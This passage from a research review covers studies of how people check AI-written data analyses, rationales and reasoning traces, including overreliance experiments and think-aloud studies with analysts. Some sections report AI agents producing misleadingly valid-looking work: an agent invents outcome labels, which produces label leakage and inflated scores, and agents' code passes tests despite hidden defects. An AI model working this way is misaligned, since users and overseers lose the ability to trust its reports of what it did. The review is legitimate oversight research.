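Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to data analysis. A language model had filled in a table with five entries, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three news articles about conservation research. The researchers replaced some entries with plausible errors, so that 30% of the entries participants saw were wrong. The 162 participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's written explanation without the article.

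The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. Their average accuracy and acceptance rates are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. If people accept a share *w* of the wrong entries, then:

accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 − 0.6*w*

In the group with written explanations, accuracy was 0.808 and the acceptance rate was 0.865. The difference is −0.057, so *w* is about 0.59, which means people caught about 41% of the errors.

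| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Errors caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Accepting every entry would have scored 70%, so people who read explanations could miss most of the errors and still look fairly accurate. The retrieved paragraphs saved time without leading people to miss so many errors, although people who saw them also rejected more correct entries. The explanations reduced accuracy most on entries that summarised or combined information, such as the main finding. For simple entries such as a location, accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

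Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each entry, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong entry anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The result therefore shows what can happen when people mistake a one-sided justification for an independent check. An explanation from a model that had tried to find errors might have worked better.

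People trusted the AI that had filled in the table more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the article and 4.3 in the group with paragraphs. They did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the paragraphs.

### When the person has information that the model lacks

Analysts often know things that are not in the data, such as a shop's closure for repairs in March. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether a model's reasoning discourages people from using such knowledge. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, guided by the outcomes of ten past cases.

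For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the right answer (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1.0 for education). The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. They set up the task so that the AI would do better than people in the first half and worse in the second.

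Participants always made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned $0.075 for each correct decision. One group saw the recommendation with no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. Another saw one line of reasoning, and the third saw three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion. The researchers condensed this text from Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and displayed it word by word.

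| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first half to second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In the second half, both brief and extensive reasoning significantly increased agreement with the AI, by 4.0 or 4.4 percentage points, which is less than one extra decision in 20. The gain in accuracy was significantly smaller than in the group without reasoning, by 2.0 points with brief reasoning and 3.2 with extensive reasoning, or about two or three decisions in 100. These effects are small. People who saw reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the improvement that the extra rating gave the other group, so "crowds out" is a strong description.

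Even those figures may overstate the harm, because the gain is the difference between the two halves and also shrinks if people do better in the first half. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so part of the smaller gain may come from higher accuracy in the first half.

Still, a small and consistent effect could matter to an organisation that makes thousands of such decisions. The effect appeared even though participants knew exactly what the AI was missing and had already committed to their own answer. Three lines of reasoning increased agreement no more than one did, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its amount.

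The text may have contained no mistake for them to find. It could assess education and experience sensibly and still lead to the wrong decision because it left out personality fit. This omission resembles the missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment, except that here the researchers had told everyone what was missing.

### Rationales for visual puzzles and logic questions

The strongest evidence that rationales can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with university students. Rationales helped in only one of the three.

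In the first experiment, 27 people solved Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing panel. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a language model's rationale or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an image model.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
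|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation raised their confidence by a modest 0.20 points and did not improve their accuracy, though 27 people are too few to rule out a small improvement. When the AI was wrong, and people most needed the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% after they saw it.

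In the second experiment, 100 people, split into five groups of 20, attempted ten puzzles each. Every group with AI help saw six correct and four wrong answers from the AI. People working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups with help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Showing rationales, heatmaps or the AI's estimated probabilities for each option did not raise scores significantly above those of the group that saw only the AI's answer.

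Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers for which people gave the right one. It was 16.2% with rationales and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The answers also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those shown with rationales, and an image model called DCNet supplied those shown with probabilities and heatmaps. The group that saw only answers got a mixture of the two. If Claude's mistakes were harder to spot, recovery would have been lower in the rationale group whatever explanation it saw.

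The third experiment used ten difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. Eighty people took part, again 20 in each group. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers, six of them correct, along with its own rationales and probabilities. The human-written explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
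|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's rationales scored 24 percentage points higher than people who saw only its answers, and they were the only group to score above the model's 60%. The 24-point difference is large enough to be significant even with 20 people per group, but its exact size is uncertain with so few people.

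Most of the improvement came from people accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, and the acceptance rate for those answers rose by 26.7 points, which added 0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points to accuracy. Error recovery rose by 20 points on the other 40%, which added 8 points. People with rationales still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The improvement in error recovery is also less certain than the improvement in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both, H(3) = 22.30 with an effect size of 0.254. Two different measures would very rarely produce identical values, so one of them is probably a copying error. The experiment also can't show that people with rationales outperformed people working alone, because nobody answered these LSAT questions without AI.

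### Different ways of presenting the reasoning

People who struggle to use a model's reasoning might do better if it were presented differently. Palod and colleagues compared five ways of presenting answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong.

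| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper concludes that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. Its figures don't support this contrast. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw full traces accepted more correct answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They also made the right judgement as often as people who saw two-sided arguments. The group with two-sided arguments accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, about seven points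 lower than the group with no explanation. But each figure rests on roughly 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

In 83.0% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the full trace in 56.5% of cases.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, also found that the formats people preferred were not the most useful. They showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it containing planted errors. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but these led to more false alarms about correct reasoning, and participants were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. In its review of earlier work, *Human-AI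 Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) mentions a similar problem with highlighted reasoning, which can help people recognise correct answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive.

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, turned traces into interactive diagrams. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided each DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarised each phase. Readers could click through to the original text. One version showed the phases as coloured blocks that filled the screen, and the other showed them along a timeline.

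Eighteen people used both versions of the diagram and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either diagram and 1.0 with raw text. They found the work less demanding with the blocks than with the raw text. When they estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its solution, the typical error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with the diagrams, but the diagrams displayed the answer.

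*ReTrace* provides almost no evidence about calibrated reliance. Participants correctly judged whether the model's answer was right in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, because the problems were easy. One problem, for example, asked how many clips someone had sold in two months. The diagrams organise the contents of the trace, so they would make an unfaithful trace easier to read but no more faithful.

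### Why rationales helped on some tasks and misled on others

The experiments with the clearest benefit and the clearest harm differ in what readers could check the explanation against. An LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each sentence of a rationale against the passage on the screen. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who read explanations could not see the article. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment needed facts that were not in the explanation, and those who could get them from sources caught more errors. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the answer.

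The form of the problem may also matter. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal rationale suits a verbal argument, but that a reader has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture before checking it. This would explain why rationales helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles. A chart or a large table might cause the same difficulty, though none of these experiments tested that.

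The experiments also differed in how informative the AI's stated confidence was. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so people could not use its probabilities to spot many of its mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, adding explanations to the AI's adjusted confidence had no significant benefit. Rationales may be more useful when a model's stated confidence is less informative.

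The purpose of the text explains the results less convincingly. Kim and colleagues and Irons and colleagues both asked a model to argue for answers that the researchers had chosen, and such text might be more misleading than a model's explanation of its own choice. But people who read Claude's explanations of its own choices in the visual puzzles corrected very few of its mistakes.

The effect of an explanation probably also depends on the reader's knowledge. When Palod and colleagues' participants said they knew the answer to a problem, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% with a full trace. When they said they could not solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. This suggests that traces help people who cannot solve a problem themselves and distract those who know the subject. The evidence is thin, however, because participants rated their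 own knowledge and few claimed to know an answer.

The studies compared here differ in several ways at once. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even their own experiments changed the task, the model and the type of explanation together, so they cannot tell which change caused the difference in results. A better test would use one model and one set of problems, give only some readers the source material, and plant contradictions in some rationales and missing steps in others. If rationales help because readers can check them against the source, they should reduce overreliance mainly among readers who have it. They should help less with missing steps than with contradictions, because a reader can find a missing step only by noticing that the rationale omits something in the source.

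## Watching data scientists, analysts and business users check a model's work

Reliance experiments measure how often people accept wrong output, but they show much less about how people check it, including where they look first, what makes them suspicious and why they let a mistake pass. Some researchers therefore sit with people while they work and ask them to think aloud, as Chen, Liao and colleagues did in their study of similar cases and feature scores.

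The participants in these studies are often professionals doing work close to their real jobs, which is rare in the online experiments. But each session takes an hour or more of a researcher's time, so the samples are small. If 4 out of 11 people find a problem, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be from 11% to 69%. The studies are therefore more useful for learning how checking goes wrong than for estimating how often it does.

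### What professionals want from explanations

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, began by asking nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners what people should be able to ask a model. They drew up six kinds of question, which they illustrated with a model that predicts house prices:

- What contributed to the predicted price of this house?
- What distinguishes the predictions for five houses in one neighbourhood?
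- How would the price change with an extra bedroom?
- Which other houses are similar?
- Where is the model unreliable? For example, can anyone trust a price of $400,000 for a new house if the model learned mostly from older houses worth $100,000 to $300,000?
- Which inputs matter most overall?

They then built an interactive program to answer such questions for additive models, and watched 12 data scientists at a large technology company use it. Participants asked what-if questions often but looked up similar cases only a couple of times each. Those new to machine learning preferred explanations of single predictions. More expert participants made more use of the curves that describe the whole model, and the most expert moved easily between the two. One of them noticed that the many small contributions at the end of a chart could add up to a sizeable part of a prediction, so the common habit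 of reading only the top few inputs would have been misleading.

Many participants used models to learn about a dataset, to find out which variables they needed to record accurately, and to persuade colleagues who would decide whether to use a model. They wanted explanations for these purposes rather than for judging predictions. Someone preparing a presentation needs a clear and convincing chart, but a chart can be both even when the model has learned something false.

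All 12 participants successfully answered the questions that Hohman and colleagues asked about the models. But the researchers also saw that participants were eager to find reasons for what an explanation showed without first asking whether it was correct. The researchers could not measure how many problems people would miss because of this habit, since they had not planted any mistakes and had used questions that directed participants where to look.

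### Six problems hidden in a notebook

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues did plant mistakes. They interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built six of these problems into a test using US census data from 1994. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Eleven data scientists, also at a large technology company, each received a printed tutorial and a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) containing the data, a trained model and one explanation tool. Six people had plots of an additive model, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model that was about equally accurate. All eleven explored freely and then answered ten questions, six of which steered them towards the problems without saying what the problems were. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a problem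 as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | How it appeared in the test | People who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |
| Badly filled gaps | An age of 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
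| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the counts in the table give 2.6. The average overstates how well they did, because the two problems that most people found hardly required a look at the charts. A question about using 1994 data today is almost enough to raise doubt by itself. The other four problems affected the data behind the charts, and participants found them in only 11 of 44 opportunities (25%).

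Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Their trust in the tool, measured by questionnaire, was 3.7 before they used it and 3.9 afterwards.

### How a spike at age 38 came to make sense

The problem with the ages shows how a professional can look straight at the evidence of a mistake and accept it. It developed in five steps:

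1. Real datasets often lack some people's ages, and analysts commonly fill the gaps with the average, which was 38 here.
2. The researchers imitated a harmful version of this by changing the age to 38 for 10% of the high earners and for nobody else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,500 out of 10,000 people are high earners, so 250 of them suddenly become 38. If another 250 people really are 38 and 80 of those are high earners, the share of high earners at that age jumps from 32% to about 66%.
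3. The model learns that being 38 makes a high income much more likely. For the altered data, this is true.
4. The chart of age against predicted income therefore has a spike at 38.
5. A reader who wonders why one birthday should matter so much can go back to the data and find far too many 38-year-olds.

Four of the 11 participants became suspicious. One of the other seven, who was using the additive plots, saw that 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot faithfully displayed what the model had learned, and the participant read it correctly but mistook an error in the data for a fact about incomes.

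Another participant did run some checks and gave the highest possible confidence rating, concluding, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to agree with the chart. Counting the people at each age would have exposed the problem, because real populations do not cluster at exactly the average age.

Some participants also trusted the tool because of its reputation. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another assumed that the developers had a good reason for displaying scores that the participant did not fully understand. Two others, however, made little use of the tool. One of them could not work out how SHAP had calculated its scores and began to doubt every answer already given.

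### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed a larger group online to see whether these patterns held. The survey used the same data, models and tools, and 197 people with machine learning experience gave usable answers. About half saw the normal charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs with the least influence on the predictions appeared to have the most, and vice versa. The scrambled charts should have alarmed anyone who was judging the content of the explanation.

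| Measure | Scrambled charts compared with normal ones | Additive plots compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | No difference | Higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | Higher |
| Mental effort | No difference | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower, but only with scrambled charts |
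| Suspicions stated in writing | No difference | No difference |
| Rating of the model as ready for use | No difference | No difference |

Scrambling made people less confident in the model, so the content of the charts affected them. But few people in any group wrote that they suspected a problem, and scrambling did not make them rate the model as less ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds rated it ready, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating. Some of those who rated it ready cited its performance figures or their own experience instead of the explanations.

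The scrambled charts may have been easier to accept because the subject was income, and almost anything about a person can seem relevant to that. One participant who had seen them connected education, full-time work, marriage and race to high pay, and concluded that this "makes actual sense".

The additive plots were easier to read, and people who used them were more sceptical of the scrambled version. This only partly supports Rudin's case for models that people can read directly. The two tools explained different models and drew different charts, so the advantage may have come from the chart design. The more readable plots also did not make people less willing to use a model that they had reason to doubt.

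Very few participants could say what the charts measured. Each chart had an axis that showed a score. Only 5.6% of participants accurately described this score for single predictions, and only 1.9% did for the other two kinds of chart. The researchers gave no credit to people who just repeated the axis label.

People who were more confident that they understood the charts did read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But reading a value off a chart is a different skill from noticing that the value makes no sense, and the ratings of 5.6 in the first study may have reflected only the ability to read values.

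People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and to be less willing to put the model into use, but the link was weak. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and saw no "red flags".

### Analysts checking an AI-written analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses that a language model had written. The participants included software engineers, programme managers and a finance manager, and 13 had no more than basic programming knowledge.

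The mistakes were real ones. The researchers gave GPT-4 660 questions about public datasets and picked 50 that it had answered wrongly. They passed these to Code Interpreter, a tool in ChatGPT that writes and runs analysis code, and it got 22 wrong. The final set of ten tasks contained eight of Code Interpreter's wrong analyses and two correct ones. In every case the code ran and produced a plausible answer:

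- Asked how many items bought in November buyers had returned, the AI added up the units instead of counting different products.
- Asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, it left out everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men".
- Asked which hotels had fallen in a ranking since 2021, it misread a column labelled "2021" as the hotel's rank in that year.

Participants worked with a design probe, a prototype built to observe behaviour rather than to be tested as a product. The left side showed the question, the AI's written explanation and its code with comments. The right side showed the original data, the tables produced at each step and the result, which people could sort and filter, along with a small chart of each column. Participants imagined that an intern had used the AI and was unsure about the answer. They could not ask the AI further questions.

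Gu and colleagues recorded 52 reviews and distinguished two ways of checking the AI's work. People checked the procedure by reading the explanation and code to see what the AI did, and checked the data by examining the tables to see whether the numbers made sense. In 41 reviews, they started with the procedure. On 31 occasions somebody noticed a possible problem without yet deciding whether it was an error, and on 17 of these they turned next to the data. For example, one person noticed that the AI had not considered Nivea Men, then filtered the original table by brand to see which products were missing.

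People often read the code with a table open beside it, or went back to the code to find where a strange value came from. General knowledge also helped. One participant objected that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie", and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like a lot.

People's backgrounds affected where they looked. Some software engineers went straight to the code, and one compared the job to reviewing a colleague's program. People who had worked with large datasets, for instance in finance, spent more time on the tables. Not knowing Python, the language of the AI's code, did not always stop people from checking the work. One participant who had never used it worked out how to answer the question in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation. Others lost confidence when they could not follow the code, and relied more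 on the written explanation or the original data.

Starting with the AI's own explanation is risky. One participant, reviewing the question about returned items, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then wrongly judged the analysis correct because the result matched. Another, a software engineer, was sceptical of a result at first but became convinced after comparing it with the explanation and code. Both used the AI's procedure, which neither had obviously misread, to judge the output it had produced, much as the data scientist in the census study tested a suspicious pattern against the data that had produced it.

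The study's appendix lists every review, which allows a rough count of how often people caught errors, although the study was not designed to measure this. Analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 reviews of a wrong analysis (72%) and in 6 of the 13 reviews of a correct one (46%). In the other 11 reviews of a wrong analysis, they noticed nothing, although one of these ended because time ran out. The problem they noticed was not always the real error, so 72% is probably too high as a detection rate. They also knew to look for mistakes, because the practice task had contained one.

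Participants often noticed errors sooner when the AI's explanation stated its assumptions. In the hotel task, the AI wrote that it was "assuming" the 2021 column contained rankings, which gave participants a specific claim to check against the data.

### Business users who were told to look for mistakes

People who cannot program have to judge an analysis from its description. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested whether such people can do this under favourable conditions. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least monthly and had no professional experience in programming or data science.

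A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, carried out eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company. Participants read a plain-language account of the methods and results but did not see the code. The researchers had checked and corrected this account so that it was complete and faithful to the code. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

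These conditions rule out several common causes of overreliance, since the explanations did not misdescribe the analysis and participants had good reasons to be suspicious and make an effort. Even so, no flaw was obvious to everyone, and some that could have led to bad business decisions went completely unnoticed.

Lack of technical knowledge was only part of the reason. Most participants failed to object when the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, a factor familiar to people in marketing. Several discussed the method in general terms instead of examining the steps. Others made mistaken criticisms, such as asking for more data to test a model than to train it. Some wanted something more concrete to look at. In one task the AI reported a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, which is in squared units of sales and of little use to a manager. Its square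 root, about 11,600, could at least have been compared with the sales figures.

People were better at spotting explicit flaws than omissions. When the AI added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named others it should have included. Similarly, readers in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps.

Virk and Liu thought people might be missing decisions buried in paragraphs, or failing to imagine what else the AI could have done. In a second survey, 18 new participants read accounts divided into labelled steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternative methods.

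The clearest effect was on a question about pricing. The AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Testing one price cannot show which is best, and people can notice this without knowing statistics.

| How the account appeared | People who noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 5 of 10 |
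| Clear steps | 8 of 9 |
| Clear steps with alternative methods | 4 of 9 |

Showing clear steps seems to have made the decision easier to see, and adding alternatives may then have distracted people from it. But the groups are so small that chance could explain both differences (by a standard exact test, p is about 0.14 for adding steps and 0.13 for adding alternatives). The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so more than the layout changed between the first two rows.

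On four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though these flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have prompted people to think harder in general. On three tasks, including the one about pricing, people did better with the steps alone. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical.

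Some of the researchers' choices about what counted as a flaw are debatable. They criticised the AI for considering only levels of advertising and other factors that the company had tried before, and were surprised that nobody objected. But a model has no evidence about levels beyond its data, and many analysts would have kept to the same limits, especially as the task asked for "reasonable ranges". Missing this flaw is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, weaker than missing the untested prices.

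### Which findings depend on older systems

Code Interpreter and Llama 3.1 are much weaker than the systems available in late 2026. A newer agent would probably avoid some of these errors, such as testing only one price, and could inspect a column before deciding what it meant. These studies therefore cannot show how often a person using a current system will get a wrong analysis. They did not show this for the older systems either, because Gu and colleagues selected tasks that the AI had failed.

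The spike at age 38 depends less on the technology because it came from the data, and a more accurate model trained on the same table would also have learned it. A capable agent might detect the surplus of 38-year-olds and warn the user. Otherwise, the user would see the same chart and be just as tempted to explain the spike.

People also check the work of newer agents in these ways. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists work with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task that a large software company had used to assess job applicants. The dataset did not record who had left, and participants could read this in the written instructions.

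Without guidance, the agent tended to invent the missing information. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a likely leaver, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model only has to learn the agent's own rule, so it can score above 90% without any evidence about who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 20 notebooks that participants submitted, only 15 contained a trained model, and 11 had label leakage.

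The researchers had chosen the task because it produced this failure, so 11 out of 15 is not a typical error rate. Participants who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, which left them with less complete notebooks. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had 20 participants, so these patterns need testing in larger studies.

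People catch obvious failures more easily than subtle ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed its tests, or passed them despite a hidden defect. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident. Some ran checks that were too general to expose the problem. These were programming tasks, but Yan and colleagues' audit found silent errors in data analysis too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a set of studies with an agent that operates a computer, found that people reading a long list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors.

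Many practitioners describe checks that work best for visible errors. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations, most of whom said they did not fully trust language models. Eight said they look for visible errors, five check a few data points and five compare summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Two read the code, and only one mentioned asking the model for an explanation to verify a result. These are self-reports, so participants may do more or less than they say. Comparing summary figures with the source data would expose an error such as a dropped year of records, but not a wrong definition that looks reasonable.

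People may also check less as systems improve. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said they examined a system's work at first but stopped once it had proved reliable. This can be a sensible use of time. Suppose an older system gets 20 analyses in 100 wrong and a careful user catches 60% of the errors, so eight get through. If a newer system gets only two wrong and a complacent user catches 20% of them, fewer than two get through. The user of the newer system is better off overall but is more likely to miss any particular error, and the remaining errors may be the ones people find hardest to see.

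## Experiments that change how an AI-written analysis is shown

An AI-written analysis can use correct data and arithmetic but still rest on an assumption that is wrong for the user. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds the right prices and adds them up correctly, but assumes that all the children live in the state and qualify for the residents' rate. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the website, finds that they match, and buys the tickets, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door.

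The researchers call such a result task-valid but not user-valid, meaning it satisfies the request as written but conflicts with something the user knew and did not mention. Requests for data analysis leave out many such details. For example, someone who asks whether a price cut raised sales rarely says how to treat the weeks when a shop was closed. A more capable agent makes fewer calculation mistakes, but it still has to make assumptions about what the user left out. If it asked the user about each one, delegating the analysis would save little time.

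Researchers have tried showing people assumptions they can edit, alternative results, the evidence the agent used, and more of its calculation. These designs are useful if they help people reject more of the unsuitable results, but it is easy to mistake a more pleasant experience for this benefit.

### More detail about a database query

In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge a model's answers more accurately when they see more of how it produced them. The 97 participants, all students with no programming background, each judged 30 answers from a small language model that translated questions into SQL database queries. They saw the question, some sample records and the query's result, but not the query itself. After each judgement, they learned whether they were right.

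One group saw only the model's confidence score for its query. A second group also saw highlights on the words in the question that had influenced the model most. The third group saw both of these, plus the query rewritten as steps in plain English, with the records at each step.

| | Confidence only | Confidence and highlighted words | Full steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 32 | 35 |
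| Correct answers accepted | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Judgements that were right | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Average time per question | 17.2 s | 18.0 s | 36.1 s |

The model was right on 17 of the 30 questions, so a person who accepted every answer would have scored 56.7%. No group did much better than that. Showing the full steps doubled the time people took and made them slightly more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers.

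The confidence scores were almost useless because the researchers averaged the model's probabilities for all the small pieces of text in a query, so one doubtful piece barely lowered the score. Suppose a query has 20 pieces, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 1 and the last one, a column name, a probability of 0.5. The average is 19.5/20 = 97.5%, even though the model is close to guessing which column to use. In the experiment, the scores were all above 95%.

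The full steps gave readers better evidence because they could see there that the query had filtered the wrong column. People who saw highlighted words or steps were more accurate on the questions they spent longer on. But careful people may both take longer and judge better, so this does not show that more reading time would help everyone. Some participants said the longest explanations were hard to follow.

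Trust, measured by questionnaire before and after the tasks, fell in all three groups. It fell least among people who saw highlighted words, the only group whose accuracy tended to rise during the experiment. Rai and colleagues conclude that a medium amount of detail works best. The evidence for this is weak, because that group's overall accuracy was no higher than the others', and the rise is a line fitted to scores that varied widely from question to question. A larger fall in trust might have been more appropriate, because participants rated the model before using it and then discovered that it was wrong 43% of the time.

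### Assumptions that people can edit

Participants in the SQL experiment could only accept or reject an answer. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) let people change the choices behind an analysis. In an earlier study that the paper cites, data scientists using ChatGPT were unaware of the assumptions it made.

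The researchers first observed how 15 people who regularly analysed data worked with a version of ChatGPT that could run code. Of their 301 prompts, 106 steered the AI's method, including 36 that corrected one of its assumptions. Another 57 helped to check results. People had to work out which assumption had caused a problem and describe the correction in the chat. There was no undo button, so one person told the AI to ignore its earlier data cleaning and start again.

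The team then built two tools in which the model writes its assumptions as editable text before writing code. The step-by-step tool handles one small part of the task at a time, with assumptions, code and a result for each part. The phase-by-phase tool covers the whole task at once, listing assumptions about each relevant column, then a plan, then the code. For comparison, a chat tool also listed its assumptions, but people could change them only by sending another message.

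Eighteen people who knew Python used each of the three tools for two tasks. The researchers chose tasks that the AI got wrong in all ten trial runs. In one task, the AI had to rank Korean dramas that belonged to a single genre, but it counted "Unknown" as a genre. Participants told the researcher when they thought they had finished. If an error remained, the researcher pointed it out and the participant continued.

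| | Chat | Step by step | Phase by phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Declared finished with an error left | 13 | 8 | 10 |
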